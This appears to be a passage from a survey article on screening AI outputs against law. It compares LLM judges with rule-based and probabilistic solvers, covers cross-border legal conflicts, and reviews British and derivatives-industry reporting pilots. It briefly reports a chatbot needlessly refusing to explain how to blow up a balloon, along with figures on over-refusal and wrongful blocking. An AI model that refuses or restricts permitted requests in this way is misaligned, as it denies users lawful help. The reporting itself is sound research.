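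A cautious model can miss many punishable posts when it has to confirm several legal elements. GPT-5 mini flagged 97% of them when it gave a direct verdict but only 14% when it judged the elements. If a model recognised each of three requirements 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would catch 73% of the punishable posts. Von Cossel acknowledges that one missed element defeats the whole verdict and that the program cannot recover.

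The test also favours judging the elements separately. The posts come from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022), which found that laypeople can label posts consistently once the legal question is broken into simpler ones. Two lay annotators answered questions about 15 elements of each post, and a formula turned their answers into a verdict. A system that also combines answers about elements is therefore more likely to match that verdict. von Cossel also left out 132 posts on which the two annotators disagreed, and the vague terms probably mattered most in those posts. The annotators agreed that a post was punishable in fewer than 132 cases.

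Some of the direct verdicts that counted as wrong would have been right for a screener in Germany. Most of the direct prompts produced flags for Holocaust denial, sometimes on a mere mention. The task covered only section 130(1), but denial is an offence under section 130(3), so a screener would be right to block it even if it picked the wrong subsection.

A legal expert labelled a smaller set of 102 posts, nine of them punishable. When GPT-4o judged the elements, it caught eight of the nine and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it caught all nine but raised 22 false alarms. The results point in the same direction, though nine posts are too few to establish much. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and used a commercial version of the method. Most of the models are also now old.

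Splitting the offence into elements doesn't make the elements precise. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* defines incitement to hatred using a test from German case law. The act must be objectively capable of creating or intensifying an "emotionally enhanced, hostile attitude" towards the group, and must be intended to do so. A model that applies "incites hatred" unreliably may be no more reliable with this test.

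*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) found that, on 150 posts from the same dataset, models did better with abstract legal information than with concrete detail. This is more consistent with von Cossel's table than it seems, because his long prompt was hardly more precise than his short one. The improvement in his table came when a program, instead of the model, drew the conclusion from the separate answers.

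### Insults and defamation

Results were more mixed for the German defamation offences, sections 185–187. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of them criminal under the answer key. It used a scheme of six questions about whether a tweet targets a person or a specific group, is disparaging, is an opinion rather than a factual claim, is a purely abusive insult, concerns a topic of public interest, and is criticism meant mainly to offend. The table shows average macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

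| Model | Section titles only | Short description | Six steps in one prompt | Six separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.683 | 0.699 | **0.715** | 0.687 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.545 | **0.639** |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.529 | 0.588 | 0.598 | **0.605** |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.380 | **0.437** |

Separate questions worked best for three of the four models, but the strongest model did better when it saw all six steps at once and gave a single verdict. With eight well-chosen examples in that prompt, it scored 0.754, the highest in the study. Scores varied much more between models than between prompts.

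GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 with only the section titles and 0.716 with separate questions. A program that called every tweet lawful would score about 0.47, which is better than the first figure. The separate questions also came with examples, so the improvement can't all be attributed to breaking up the task. The model also had to answer almost immediately, without reasoning first. The answer key again came from the same six questions.

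No version was good enough to use without human supervision. In its best run with automatically selected examples, Gemma-4 26B missed 26% of the criminal tweets, and more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to sort tweets before a person reviews them.

The scheme stops at the third question when a tweet makes a damaging factual claim, because a court would need evidence to decide whether the claim is true, and the tweet doesn't contain that evidence. The researchers treated these undecided cases as not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused. If a chatbot invented a bribery allegation against a named mayor, the scheme would therefore clear it. A screener for AI outputs needs a different default or a way to check such claims.

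### When the text doesn't contain the fact

Missing facts are common, and a language model that must answer yes or no has to guess them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLens*, give the example of somebody who accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Most LLM judges would call the consent valid, but if the user is a child under 13 in the European Union, it isn't enough without a guardian's approval. Their system lets the model say that it doesn't know. For the GDPR it works like this:

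1. People, with help from GPT-4o, sort the articles into four levels: the law's scope, special conditions (such as those for children or health data), ordinary provisions and general principles.
2. A language model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each rule, without giving an overall verdict.
3. A program combines the answers within each level. If levels conflict, the scope of the law has priority, followed by special conditions, ordinary provisions and general principles.
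4. If the program finds no basis for permitting the conduct, it returns "prohibited".

For the AI Act, the model instead answers ten multiple-choice questions, most with a "none of the above" option, and a program determines the verdict from the answers.

| Model | AI Act: direct / ContextLens | GDPR: direct / ContextLens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% / 88.1% | 92.2% / 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% / 86.3% | 87.6% / 81.9% |
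| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% / 89.2% | 92.0% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% / 86.3% | 90.4% / 80.9% |

The system helped every model here on the AI Act. It helped none on the GDPR, and the three reasoning models lost between six and ten points there. The AI Act questions come from an online compliance checker, and the test cases are invented. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark, reports that such cases were built from official compliance toolkits. If the cases and the questions share a source, the gain will be smaller on cases from other sources.

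One GDPR failure concerned a Microsoft notice telling users about changes to its privacy policy. The answer key lists this as permitted. Gemini answered that users hadn't consented and gave no definite answer on whether a contract covered the processing, so the program found no basis for permitting it and returned its default, "prohibited". This default explains only a small part of the losses. DeepSeek-R1's answers triggered it in 26 of 628 cases, and excluding those raises the model's accuracy only from 80.9% to 83.2%.

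Code-as-Auditor treats missing facts the opposite way, and doesn't count an unproved condition as a violation. GPT-5 first turns each provision into code that tests whether the provision applies and whether the conduct complies with it. A second prompt scores the code and sends it back for correction up to ten times. The code needs answers to a checklist. For each case, a model expands every checklist item into factual and counterfactual questions about who acted, what they did, when and where, to find evidence of what happened and ways the conduct might have broken the rule. Each answer is True, False or None, where None means the record doesn't contain the answer.

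The questions about time are useful because a model can easily miss a deadline. In one Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not disclose this on its website until October 2021. An LLM judge identified the disclosure and found no violation. Code-as-Auditor included a question on whether the agency had disclosed the details in June 2020, and the answer was no.

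Kim and colleagues tested this on 406 decisions by South Korea's data protection authority, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer the questions. Code-as-Auditor had an F1 score of 55.3 for identifying the violated articles, compared with 29.4 when the same model judged directly. The model found more of the violations when judging directly (87.5% against 80.0%), but the scores imply that only about 18% of the violations it reported were real, compared with 42% for Code-as-Auditor. Without the expanded questions, the share of violations the system found fell by 38 points. The cases were summaries that GPT-5 had written from finished decisions, so somebody had already picked out the relevant facts, and raw material would be harder to judge.

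If a request doesn't specify whether a swastika poster is for teaching, ContextLens would block it by default. Code-as-Auditor's result depends on how the encoder phrases the condition. If the condition is "the poster has no lawful purpose", it would be unproven and the poster would pass. A company should choose this default deliberately for each norm, based on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

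### Probabilities in place of yes and no

*PL-Guard* keeps the model's doubt and passes it to the solver. The system asks a language model whether a statement is true, such as "the request is harmful", and compares the probabilities that the model's next word will be "True" or "False":

```
p = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))
```

ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog, then calculates how likely each rule is to apply. If the most likely violation has a probability above 0.5, the chatbot must refuse or rewrite its answer. Otherwise, if a rule about unnecessary refusals has a probability above 0.5, it must answer helpfully.

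In one test, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 that the chatbot had refused and 0.621 that the request was harmless in context. The product of the two, about 0.54, was just high enough for the system to instruct the chatbot to answer.

Multiplying the probabilities can also cause a likely violation to be missed. If a rule has two conditions and each is 70% likely, the product is 0.49, which is below the threshold. The calculation treats the conditions as independent, although a harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely.

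In the test, the chatbot with PL-Guard gave harmful help in response to 1 of 200 unsafe requests, and refused or needlessly limited its answers to 36 of 250 safe ones. With an LLM judge instead, those counts were 12 and 13. Both systems used the same small, old model, and another language model graded the answers.

The chatbot gave harmful help four times when the policy was split into four statements for the model to assess, and once when it was split into 16. Splitting it into 24 brought no further improvement.

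PL-Guard was stricter than the LLM judge, while von Cossel's element-by-element assessment was more lenient than a direct verdict. The structure of the rules helps explain this. Any one of eight conditions is enough to violate PL-Guard's policy, whereas a post must meet all three requirements of Section 130(1). Breaking a question into parts can therefore push errors towards strictness or leniency, depending on whether the parts are joined by "or" or "and".

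### Sending the doubtful part to a person

Supporters of hybrid screeners can reply that the breakdown still helps with vague terms, because it shows which part was doubtful. A lawyer who receives the exhibition poster could decide only whether it is art, without working through the whole case. An LLM judge's paragraph of reasoning may not isolate that question as clearly.

A company that deferred every case in which a model flagged a missing fact would have almost no automatic screening left. The three models that Li and colleagues examined flagged at least one missing fact in 98–100% of cases, and about five to seven per case on average. Two graduate students with legal training agreed with almost all of the doubts they checked. But on the GDPR, the models' lists of missing facts often differed, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

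A company could send a person only the cases in which the model is unsure about one important provision, such as Article 6 of the GDPR. That article lists the possible legal bases for using personal data, such as consent or a contract. The table shows what would happen if the company sent every case in which the model was unsure about Article 6, as calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Cases deferred, out of 628 | Error rate with no deferral | Error rate among the cases left |
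|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 265 (42%) | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 371 (59%) | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 473 (75%) | 11.1% | 11.6% |

Deferring on cases where GPT-4o-mini is uncertain nearly halves the error rate, but with Llama this works no better than picking cases at random. The reply therefore holds for some models but not others, and a company has to test whether deferral works on its own model before relying on it.

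How often a model expresses doubt also depends on the prompt. When Gnadt and colleagues gave Gemma-4 26B the six separate questions without examples, it asked for more information 648 times, or on about a fifth of the tweets, because it was unclear whom a word like "they" referred to. With examples in the prompt, it almost always answered, although the tweets were just as ambiguous.

A solver can at least ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect the verdict. It can run the encoding with the uncertain fact set to true, then to false, and defer only if the verdict changes. Whether the image counts as art makes no difference for a cat poster, but it decides the verdict on the swastika for the exhibition. Five uncertain facts need at most 32 runs, which take a solver very little time. Li and colleagues counted every "not sure", so their figures don't show how many deferrals this would avoid.

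Such a filter misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. When somebody asked PL-Guard's chatbot how to obtain another person's official record, the model put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and that the answer was harmful at 0.107. The solver multiplied them to get 0.006 and allowed the answer. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but the answer only directed the user to the relevant government office, and the researchers think it was arguably safe. They warn that they haven't checked whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. A company could check its own screener's probabilities by having lawyers label a sample of the posters that the screener classified with high confidence, along with those it deferred.

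## Conflicting norms and differences between jurisdictions

Even when a screener has every fact about a poster right, one norm can forbid the poster while another permits it. Within a single country, lawyers have long-standing principles for deciding which norm takes precedence. Countries share no such principles for ranking their laws against each other, so a screener that works across borders first has to decide which country's law to consult.

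### Higher, more specific and later rules

Lawyers usually resolve a conflict between two rules by preferring the one from the higher authority, the more specific one or the later one. An encoder uses these principles to fill in the superiority relation, the ordering that determines which of two conflicting rules prevails.

To rank rules by authority, the encoder gives each a level, such as 3 for a constitution, 2 for a statute and 1 for a city ordinance. But the Supreme Court struck down the whole of St. Paul's ordinance against swastikas, so the right encoding deletes it. If the encoder only ranked the ordinance below the First Amendment, it would give way only where the two conflicted. It would still apply to a swastika nailed to a family's door as a threat, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Deletion also fits the theory of the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held, according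 to *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018), that a norm is valid only if somebody created it in agreement with higher valid norms.

In simple cases a program can work out which rule is more specific. It looks for a rule that has all of the other rule's conditions and at least one more. The teaching exception, as encoded earlier, fails this test because its only condition is `teaching`, while the ban's conditions are `symbol` and `germany`. The encoder has to write it out in full:

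```
r1: symbol, germany ⇒O ¬disseminate
r2: symbol, germany, teaching ⇒P disseminate
```

Ranking rules by date only requires comparing years. The ranking matters when a legislature passes a new rule but leaves an older, incompatible one in force. Most amendments don't need it, because the new text replaces the old.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a parliament let museums show banned symbols in 2010, then banned the symbols everywhere in 2020. The ban is later but the museum rule is more specific, so an encoder who applied both principles would rank each rule above the other. Lawyers usually consider authority first, then specificity, and use dates only to break ties, so the museums would keep their exception. Parliament can override this presumption by stating that the new ban has no exceptions.

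Even a fixed order of principles can produce a loop. Take four invented rules about displaying posters:

```
b1 (2015): school, symbol    ⇒O ¬display
p1 (2020): school            ⇒P display
b2 (2015): election, uniform ⇒O ¬display
p2 (2020): election          ⇒P display
```

A party hangs an election poster in a school, and the poster shows both a banned symbol and a uniform, so all four rules apply. By specificity, b1 > p1 and b2 > p2. Specificity doesn't rank p1 against b2 or p2 against b1, so those pairs are ranked by date, which gives p1 > b2 and p2 > b1. The solver can then prove the ban, because b1 overrides p1 and b2 overrides p2, but it can also prove the permission, because p2 overrides b1 and p1 overrides b2. The consistency proof for defeasible deontic logic assumes a ranking without loops because a loop like this one allows contradictory conclusions. A program can check the encoding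 for loops before anyone uses it, but a lawyer has to decide how to break them.

### Conflicts that no ranking settles

Two conflicting rules may have the same authority and date, with neither more specific than the other. A *sceptical* logic, such as defeasible deontic logic, then proves neither of the opposing duties. A *credulous* approach, which answer set programming can provide, returns each possible answer separately. The credulous result is more useful to a lawyer who has to review the case, because it shows what follows from each choice.

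When one norm requires an act and another forbids it, the encoder still has to settle whether the act is permitted, because other norms may depend on it. Governatori and Mullins imagine a third norm that takes effect only if the act is permitted. They would treat both doing the act and not doing it as permitted, so the third norm would apply. If neither were permitted, a person would break the law whatever they did. They reject that outcome because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts, which makes it reasonable to treat the law as consistent.

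The reason for a permission can matter as well. In their tax example, anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year must pay Italian tax on their worldwide income. A second section exempts citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy, if they keep their fiscal residence in their home country. A third requires anyone who is exempt for another reason and chooses not to pay in Italy to declare where they do pay. Somebody who stayed for 100 days is exempt only because no duty arose, which is a weak permission, so the third section applies. It doesn't apply to the treaty citizen, who has an explicit exemption. If the solver recorded both people as "exempt", it couldn't determine which of them must make the declaration.

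A permission derived from an unresolved conflict between laws is a poor reason to approve a poster, especially when the laws come from different countries. Deriving the permission this way assumes that the law is a consistent whole, and nobody has undertaken to keep German and American law consistent with each other.

### Choosing whose law applies

None of the ranking principles works between sovereign states. Neither the German parliament nor the American Congress is the higher authority, and a German statute doesn't lose its force because an American one is newer. Private international law avoids the problem in matters such as contracts and accidents by choosing a single country's law for each dispute.

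Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, give the example of an Italian company that fails to deliver goods to a British one under a contract governed by US law. Under Italian law, a seller who had taken proper care might owe nothing, while US law is stricter and would make the seller pay. An Italian court hears the case but applies US law, so it doesn't have to weigh the two laws against each other.

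Logicians model this with a separate rule set, or *module*, for each legal system. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each country's module contains its own rules, definitions and rankings.
2. A case begins in the module of the country where somebody sues. That module's rules on jurisdiction determine whether the country's courts may hear it.
3. If they may, the same module's choice-of-law rules name the legal system to apply, which can be a foreign one.
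4. The solver puts the question to the chosen module and ignores the others.

*Arg-tuProlog*, by Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, presents a tool for this kind of reasoning. The tool can also hold several interpretations of a rule. *Legal Knowledge Representation in the domain of Private International Law*, by Contissa and Sartor, describes a related system in Prolog.

Separate modules prevent one country's exceptions from applying to another's bans. They also allow the same word to have different definitions, such as "public" in the German and French modules.

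Each country's module contains its own choice-of-law rules because these rules are national law too, as Kelsen argued. The outcome can therefore depend on which country's court hears the case. In 2000, a Paris court applied French law to users' auctions of Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American website because the harm had occurred in France, and it ordered Yahoo to block access to the auction pages. The auctions would have been lawful if the court had applied the law of the place where the sellers posted the items.

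Choosing one legal system doesn't remove every conflict. Rotolo and Sartor describe mandatory domestic rules that override whatever foreign law the court would otherwise apply, and a public policy exception for foreign rules that violate the court's own basic principles. An encoder has to add these to the home country's module as rules that outrank the foreign ones, but this ranking holds only in that country's courts.

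The court may also struggle to interpret the foreign law. Rotolo and Sartor describe a case in which a Cameroonian woman asked an Italian court to declare an Italian man the father of her daughter. Italian rules required the court to apply the law of Cameroon, the child's country of nationality. Cameroonian law allows such a claim only within two years after the man stopped living with the mother or stopped contributing to the child's *entretien* (support) and education. So the Italian court had to decide what counts as *entretien*, a term open to several readings even in Cameroon.

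Private international law picks one legal system, but several countries' criminal laws can cover the same act. A German citizen in Ohio who posts a swastika that people in Germany can see may be subject to section 86a, even if American law allows the post. For a poster screener, the selection step in this design should therefore return a set of countries instead of one, and the screener should clear a poster only if none of those countries' modules forbids it.

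### Rules with dates

Each module also needs a history. Nguyen and colleagues point to extensions of defeasible logic that handle time, so that a rule can begin and end. The simplest version gives each rule a start date and, if the legislature has repealed it, an end date:

```
r4 [from t]: symbol, posted_abroad, visible_in_germany,
             tie_to_germany ⇒O ¬disseminate
```

Here t is the day German law extended the ban to such posts from abroad. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted a man over posts he had made in the Czech Republic before t, so r4 doesn't apply to him. r4 would apply to an identical post made the day after t.

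A screener needs the version of the law that applies on the relevant date. German criminal courts generally apply the law in force when the person acted, but if the law changes before the judgment, they apply the mildest version. A screener may therefore need two versions of section 86a to investigate an old complaint. To check a new poster, it needs the current version and any change that will take effect while the poster is still up.

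Dated rules also let a company reconstruct why it blocked a user's image last March. With an LLM judge, the company would have to keep the old prompt and the old model, and even then a second run might produce a different verdict.

### One symbol in three countries

Even with a module for each country, the company has to choose a policy for users in different places. It could apply the strictest law to everyone, apply each user's local law, or defer whenever the laws disagree.

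The table compares these policies for two outputs, a swastika poster for the street and a history worksheet with a swastika on it. The countries are Germany, the United States and an invented Country X, which bans the symbol without exceptions. The company receives 100 requests for each output from each country. In the local-law column, the screener places 10 of every 100 users in the wrong country, five in each of the other two. It makes no other mistakes.

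| 100 requests each | Law there | Strictest law everywhere | User's local law, 10% of locations wrong | Defer if the laws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street poster, Germany | Unlawful | No errors | 5 wrong clearances | 100 deferrals |
| Street poster, United States | Lawful | 100 wrong blocks | 10 wrong blocks | 100 deferrals |
| Street poster, Country X | Unlawful | No errors | 5 wrong clearances | 100 deferrals |
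| Worksheet, Germany | Lawful | 100 wrong blocks | 5 wrong blocks | 100 deferrals |
| Worksheet, United States | Lawful | 100 wrong blocks | 5 wrong blocks | 100 deferrals |
| Worksheet, Country X | Unlawful | No errors | 10 wrong clearances | 100 deferrals |
| **Total** | | **300 wrong blocks** | **20 wrong blocks, 20 wrong clearances** | **600 deferrals** |

If every location were right, the local-law policy would make no errors. With one location in ten wrong, the screener puts 60 users in the wrong place, and 40 of them get the wrong verdict. The other 20 get the right verdict by luck, like the user in Munich whom the screener places in Country X.

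The strictest-law policy never clears an unlawful poster, but it wrongly blocks more material with every country the company enters. If the company served only Germany and the United States, the policy would wrongly block 100 street posters and no worksheets. Adding Country X triples the number of wrongful blocks, and teachers in Hamburg are denied a lawful worksheet because of a law that doesn't apply to them.

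Deferring every request only moves the work to lawyers. A better screener applies local law and defers only when the evidence of a user's location conflicts, for instance when the billing address and the internet connection point to different countries. Suppose the evidence conflicts for four in five of the misplaced users and one in ten of the rest. The screener would then defer 102 of the 600 requests and make four wrong blocks and four wrong clearances.

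The best policy depends on how much each error and deferral costs. If a wrong clearance costs €100, a wrong block €1 and a deferral €0.50, applying local law with location errors costs €2,020. The version that defers on inconsistent evidence costs €455, while blocking everything and deferring everything each cost €300. If a wrong clearance costs €20 and a wrong block €2, the version that defers on inconsistent evidence is by far the cheapest, at €139. The strictest-law policy looks cheap in the first case only because the company assigns such a low cost to refusing lawful requests.

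### Guessing the country from the language

A language model can also introduce its own location errors. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, each in English and Chinese, on topics such as unemployment insurance or legal protections for free expression. An annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

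When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts used China's. Without that instruction, many replies compared several countries or stayed general, but the prompt's language still shifted the rest in the same direction. This happened with all seven models, whether an American or a Chinese company had made them.

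The models were answering questions, not screening outputs, and the prompts had much less detail than real requests. But the single-answer condition is closer to screening, because a screener has to return one verdict. An LLM judge that doesn't know the user's country might apply American law to an English-speaking student in Munich and approve the poster. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the user's location or state which country's rules they are assuming. A screener can take the country from the user's account and put it in the judge's prompt.

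On Facebook's form for reporting illegal content, reproduced in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), the user selects the country whose law the content supposedly violates. For Germany, the form then lists individual offences, including section 86a. This works for content somebody has already seen, but a system that checks images before delivery can't rely on a complaint to identify the relevant country.

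### When no output satisfies both laws

The strictest-law policy assumes that one law is stricter than another, which isn't always so. *HatePRISM* (2025) compared the hate speech laws of several countries and found that all except the United States regulate hate speech, but they share no common definition of it. One country may protect a group that another leaves out, and allow a symbol that the other bans. The strictest-law policy then has to combine the bans from every country.

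Even that fails when one country requires what another forbids. India's Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961 makes it an offence to publish a map of the country that doesn't match the official ones, which show all of Jammu and Kashmir as Indian. Pakistan's Surveying and Mapping Act, as amended in 2020, forbids maps that depart from the country's official map, which shows the region differently. If somebody asks an image generator for a map of South Asia to publish in both countries, publishing it will break at least one of these laws wherever the generator draws the border.

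The company can make a separate version for each country, provided that each map is shown only in the country it was made for. It can also refuse to draw the map, since neither law requires anyone to publish one. Refusal works whenever the laws only restrict what an output may contain, but it fails when one country's law requires something, such as a warning or a disclosure, that another country's law forbids.

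Governatori and Mullins discuss a similar trap in contract law. A company had planned to use two ships for two contracts, and one ship sank. It could no longer perform both contracts, but the court still held it in breach of the one it gave up and ordered it to pay damages. They conclude that a solver should derive both duties, each with its own remedy:

```
⇒O contract_1 ⊗ damages_1
⇒O contract_2 ⊗ damages_2
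```

When two countries' laws conflict, this encoding is more useful to a screener than a bare "conflict" message because it lists what the company would owe for breaking each law. A person can then make the decision.

### Two systems that mix sources of law

The few systems built for more than one source of law haven't yet had to handle such conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues designed a group of language-model checkers to review plans for moving personal data between countries. One checker interprets the law, another looks at the business context, a third assesses risks, and a coordinator then gives the verdict. However, they tested the system on only one article of Japanese law.

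Across all 200 cases, the group was right 72% of the time and a single model 51%. On the 50 ambiguous ones, both were right only 40% of the time, and the group took 9.3 seconds per case compared with 1.4 for the single model.

The researchers hope to add checkers that specialise in European and Californian privacy law. The coordinator would then have to combine results differently. At present it gives more weight to more confident checkers, which makes sense when they all analyse the same law. But a high-confidence result from the Californian checker shouldn't override a low-confidence result from the European one on whether a transfer is lawful in Europe.

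Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault gave their LLM judge a single searchable index of thirteen legal texts: three from the Canadian federal government, four from Quebec, three from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international treaties. Their paper describes no ranking among them, although in Canada a valid federal law generally prevails over a conflicting provincial one.

The judge's fixed summary draws on only three of the collection's 847 passages, so at most three of the thirteen documents inform any score. The test texts are statements by invented governments, such as an announcement of an embargo on medicines, and don't test what happens when Quebec law and federal law disagree.

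### Benchmarks that cover several countries

No published benchmark appears to check the same AI output against several countries' laws. *CrossLex* comes closest, with 6,149 questions about how the laws of China, California and Germany apply to the same facts. In its hardest task, the model must match each of the three legal systems to the correct conclusion from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

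| Model | Questions about one legal system | Choosing the right combination | Matching all three | China matched | California matched | Germany matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

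The researchers conclude that models can know each jurisdiction's law and still match a conclusion to the wrong jurisdiction. Llama's scores fit this explanation, since it often gets one or two of the three matches right. The scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini don't fit it well. If all the figures cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got all three matches wrong on at least 42% of them and Gemini on at least 48%, even though both almost never miss a question about a single legal system.

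This is odder because the researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all agreed on its answer. Slightly older versions of these two models had therefore already agreed on the matching questions. A problem with the answer format, or with how a program read the answers, could explain the drop better than confusion about German law. Removing questions that divided strong models probably also inflated the near-perfect scores on the easier tasks.

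The models' citations were weaker than their answers. On questions about one legal system, the four commercial models scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 for citing the right legal sources. Citation accuracy matters when a screener must show users which law a blocked image would break.

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,342 queries based on the customs and laws of 50 countries. Some queries describe a situation without naming a country, and a good answer has to mention the places where that situation would cause trouble. The benchmark grades a chatbot's replies but doesn't test whether a model can judge an output under each country's law.

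In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025) used the privacy laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada, but deliberately tied each piece of code to only one of them. *SingGuard* (2026) changes the rules while keeping the content the same, so that the correct verdict can flip, but its rules are safety policies, not national laws.

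*EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Chinese and EU law for more than 4,435 questions. Some are dilemmas in which obeying one statute means breaking another, as with the map of South Asia. The scoring checks whether an answer includes required points and avoids prohibited ones. It can therefore measure how well a model handles a conflict described in the question, but not whether a screener would notice the conflict in an ordinary request for a map.

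## What deployed compliance systems have shown

Banks, tax offices and legislative drafters have some experience of what it takes to keep encoded rules correct for years, and of whether anybody still uses them once the funding stops. Benchmarks can't measure either. Encoded rules have done best where many organisations need the same rule and the facts are already in a database. AI outputs are mostly free text and pictures, so these systems are a better guide to the upkeep of an output screener than to its accuracy.

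### Two British pilots

Every regulated financial firm in Britain has to send reports to its regulators, and each firm turns the reporting instructions into software for itself. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and six large firms spent six months testing an alternative, in which the regulator would publish the instructions as code. They encoded two rules, which FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes. In simplified form, the rules are

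```
mortgages above 4.5 × the borrower's income ÷ all mortgages sold ≤ 15%
core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 4.5%
```

Subject experts and engineers wrote the rules in JavaScript, and a prototype ran them on synthetic data. Few laws are more precise than these two, yet the team found that even instructions meant to be unambiguous often lack the detail that code needs. A person then has to add assumptions, such as whether a bonus counts as income. The team also considered several ways of turning regulation into code and concluded that nobody had yet shown any of them would work on a large scale.

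The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* examines whether digital reporting is worth the money. It estimates what a large lender spends each year on staff for mortgage reporting, and what it would spend if regulators published the rules as code and a central body ran a shared system.

| Yearly cost for a large lender | Now | With shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | £170,000 | £60,000 |
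| Preparing the data | £320,000 | £330,000 |
| Producing the reports | £440,000 | £220,000 |
| Sending the reports | £70,000 | £30,000 |
| Answering queries | £140,000 | £110,000 |
| Share of the central body | £0 | £361,000 |
| **Total (rounded)** | **£1,140,000** | **£1,118,000** |

Shared code would cut the cost of interpretation by about two-thirds, but interpretation is only about 15% of the total cost. Preparing the data costs nearly twice as much as interpretation and wouldn't get any cheaper. The central body's costs would offset almost all of the lender's savings.

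The team estimated that this body would cost £5.31 million to set up and £3.03 million a year to run. The team also compared four ways of introducing the system.

| Assumption | Lender's position after ten years | Year in which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage reports only | £457,000 worse off | Not within ten years |
| Mortgage reports, reusing existing standards | £3.59 million better off | 3 |
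| Mortgage reports, with a £3 million rule change soon after launch | £661,000 better off | 4 |
| Three kinds of report | £8.65 million better off | 7 |

These results depend heavily on who pays for the central body. The second row is so favourable because the model removes the lender's whole share of that cost, although the scenario still requires some central system to generate reports. The first row may be too pessimistic. If six lenders split half of the running cost equally, as they do with the setup cost, each would pay about £252,000 a year instead of £361,000, and a system for mortgages alone would break even in about seven years.

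The project team based these estimates on small surveys. The estimates exclude the firms' technology costs and all of the regulators' costs, and the FCA warns that they aren't the regulators' official view. They are still the most useful evidence on costs from any of these projects, because the regulators and banks had no product to sell.

Neither pilot led to a live system. PA Consulting reviewed the work and advised the regulators to build a dictionary of precisely defined terms first, and to wait for better tools before choosing a way to write executable rules. In the first half of 2020, the FCA and the Bank of England began working separately on data collection. According to the Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2*, the project ended when the proof of concept was complete. The two regulators later drew up a joint programme on data collection. As one part of it, which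 requires no encoding, the FCA plans to test a way of retiring reports that nobody needs any more, according to the Bank of England.

### One reading of the rules for many banks

The derivatives industry took the same idea further. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks have to report their derivatives trades to regulators around the world. The British team found that four large firms spent an average of about £7.1 million a year on this reporting, roughly six times the cost of mortgage reporting. The firms reported to seven jurisdictions on average, so they had much more duplicated work to eliminate. They also already had common data standards, which mortgage lenders lacked.

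The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, released its own Digital Regulatory Reporting code in November 2022. The code now covers the reporting rules of regulators in the United States, Japan, the EU, the UK, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong. ISDA (2025) describes how it works:

1. Working groups agree on what each rule requires. More than 20 institutions contribute to the project.
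2. The project publishes the agreed reading as open code that people can read and computers can run.
3. Each firm converts its trade records into a common format.
4. The code produces a report and checks it, and the firm sends it to a trade repository, which collects such reports for regulators.

By November 2025, JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation and Banque Pictet were using the code, and 15 other firms were testing it. The French investment bank Natixis CIB has since put it into production, and LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, has built it into a platform for processing trades, according to Mondo Visione. ISDA is working with DTCC, a large American clearing company, to extend the code to reports under revised EU and UK rules they expect in 2027.

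Firms took 12 to 21 months to introduce the code. Adding another regulator then usually took less than three months, most of it spent on testing. One firm reused 92% of its existing code for the Canadian rules. Another said its initial cost was 30% of its budget for a major rewrite of the EU rules. Some firms said they had cut costs by up to half.

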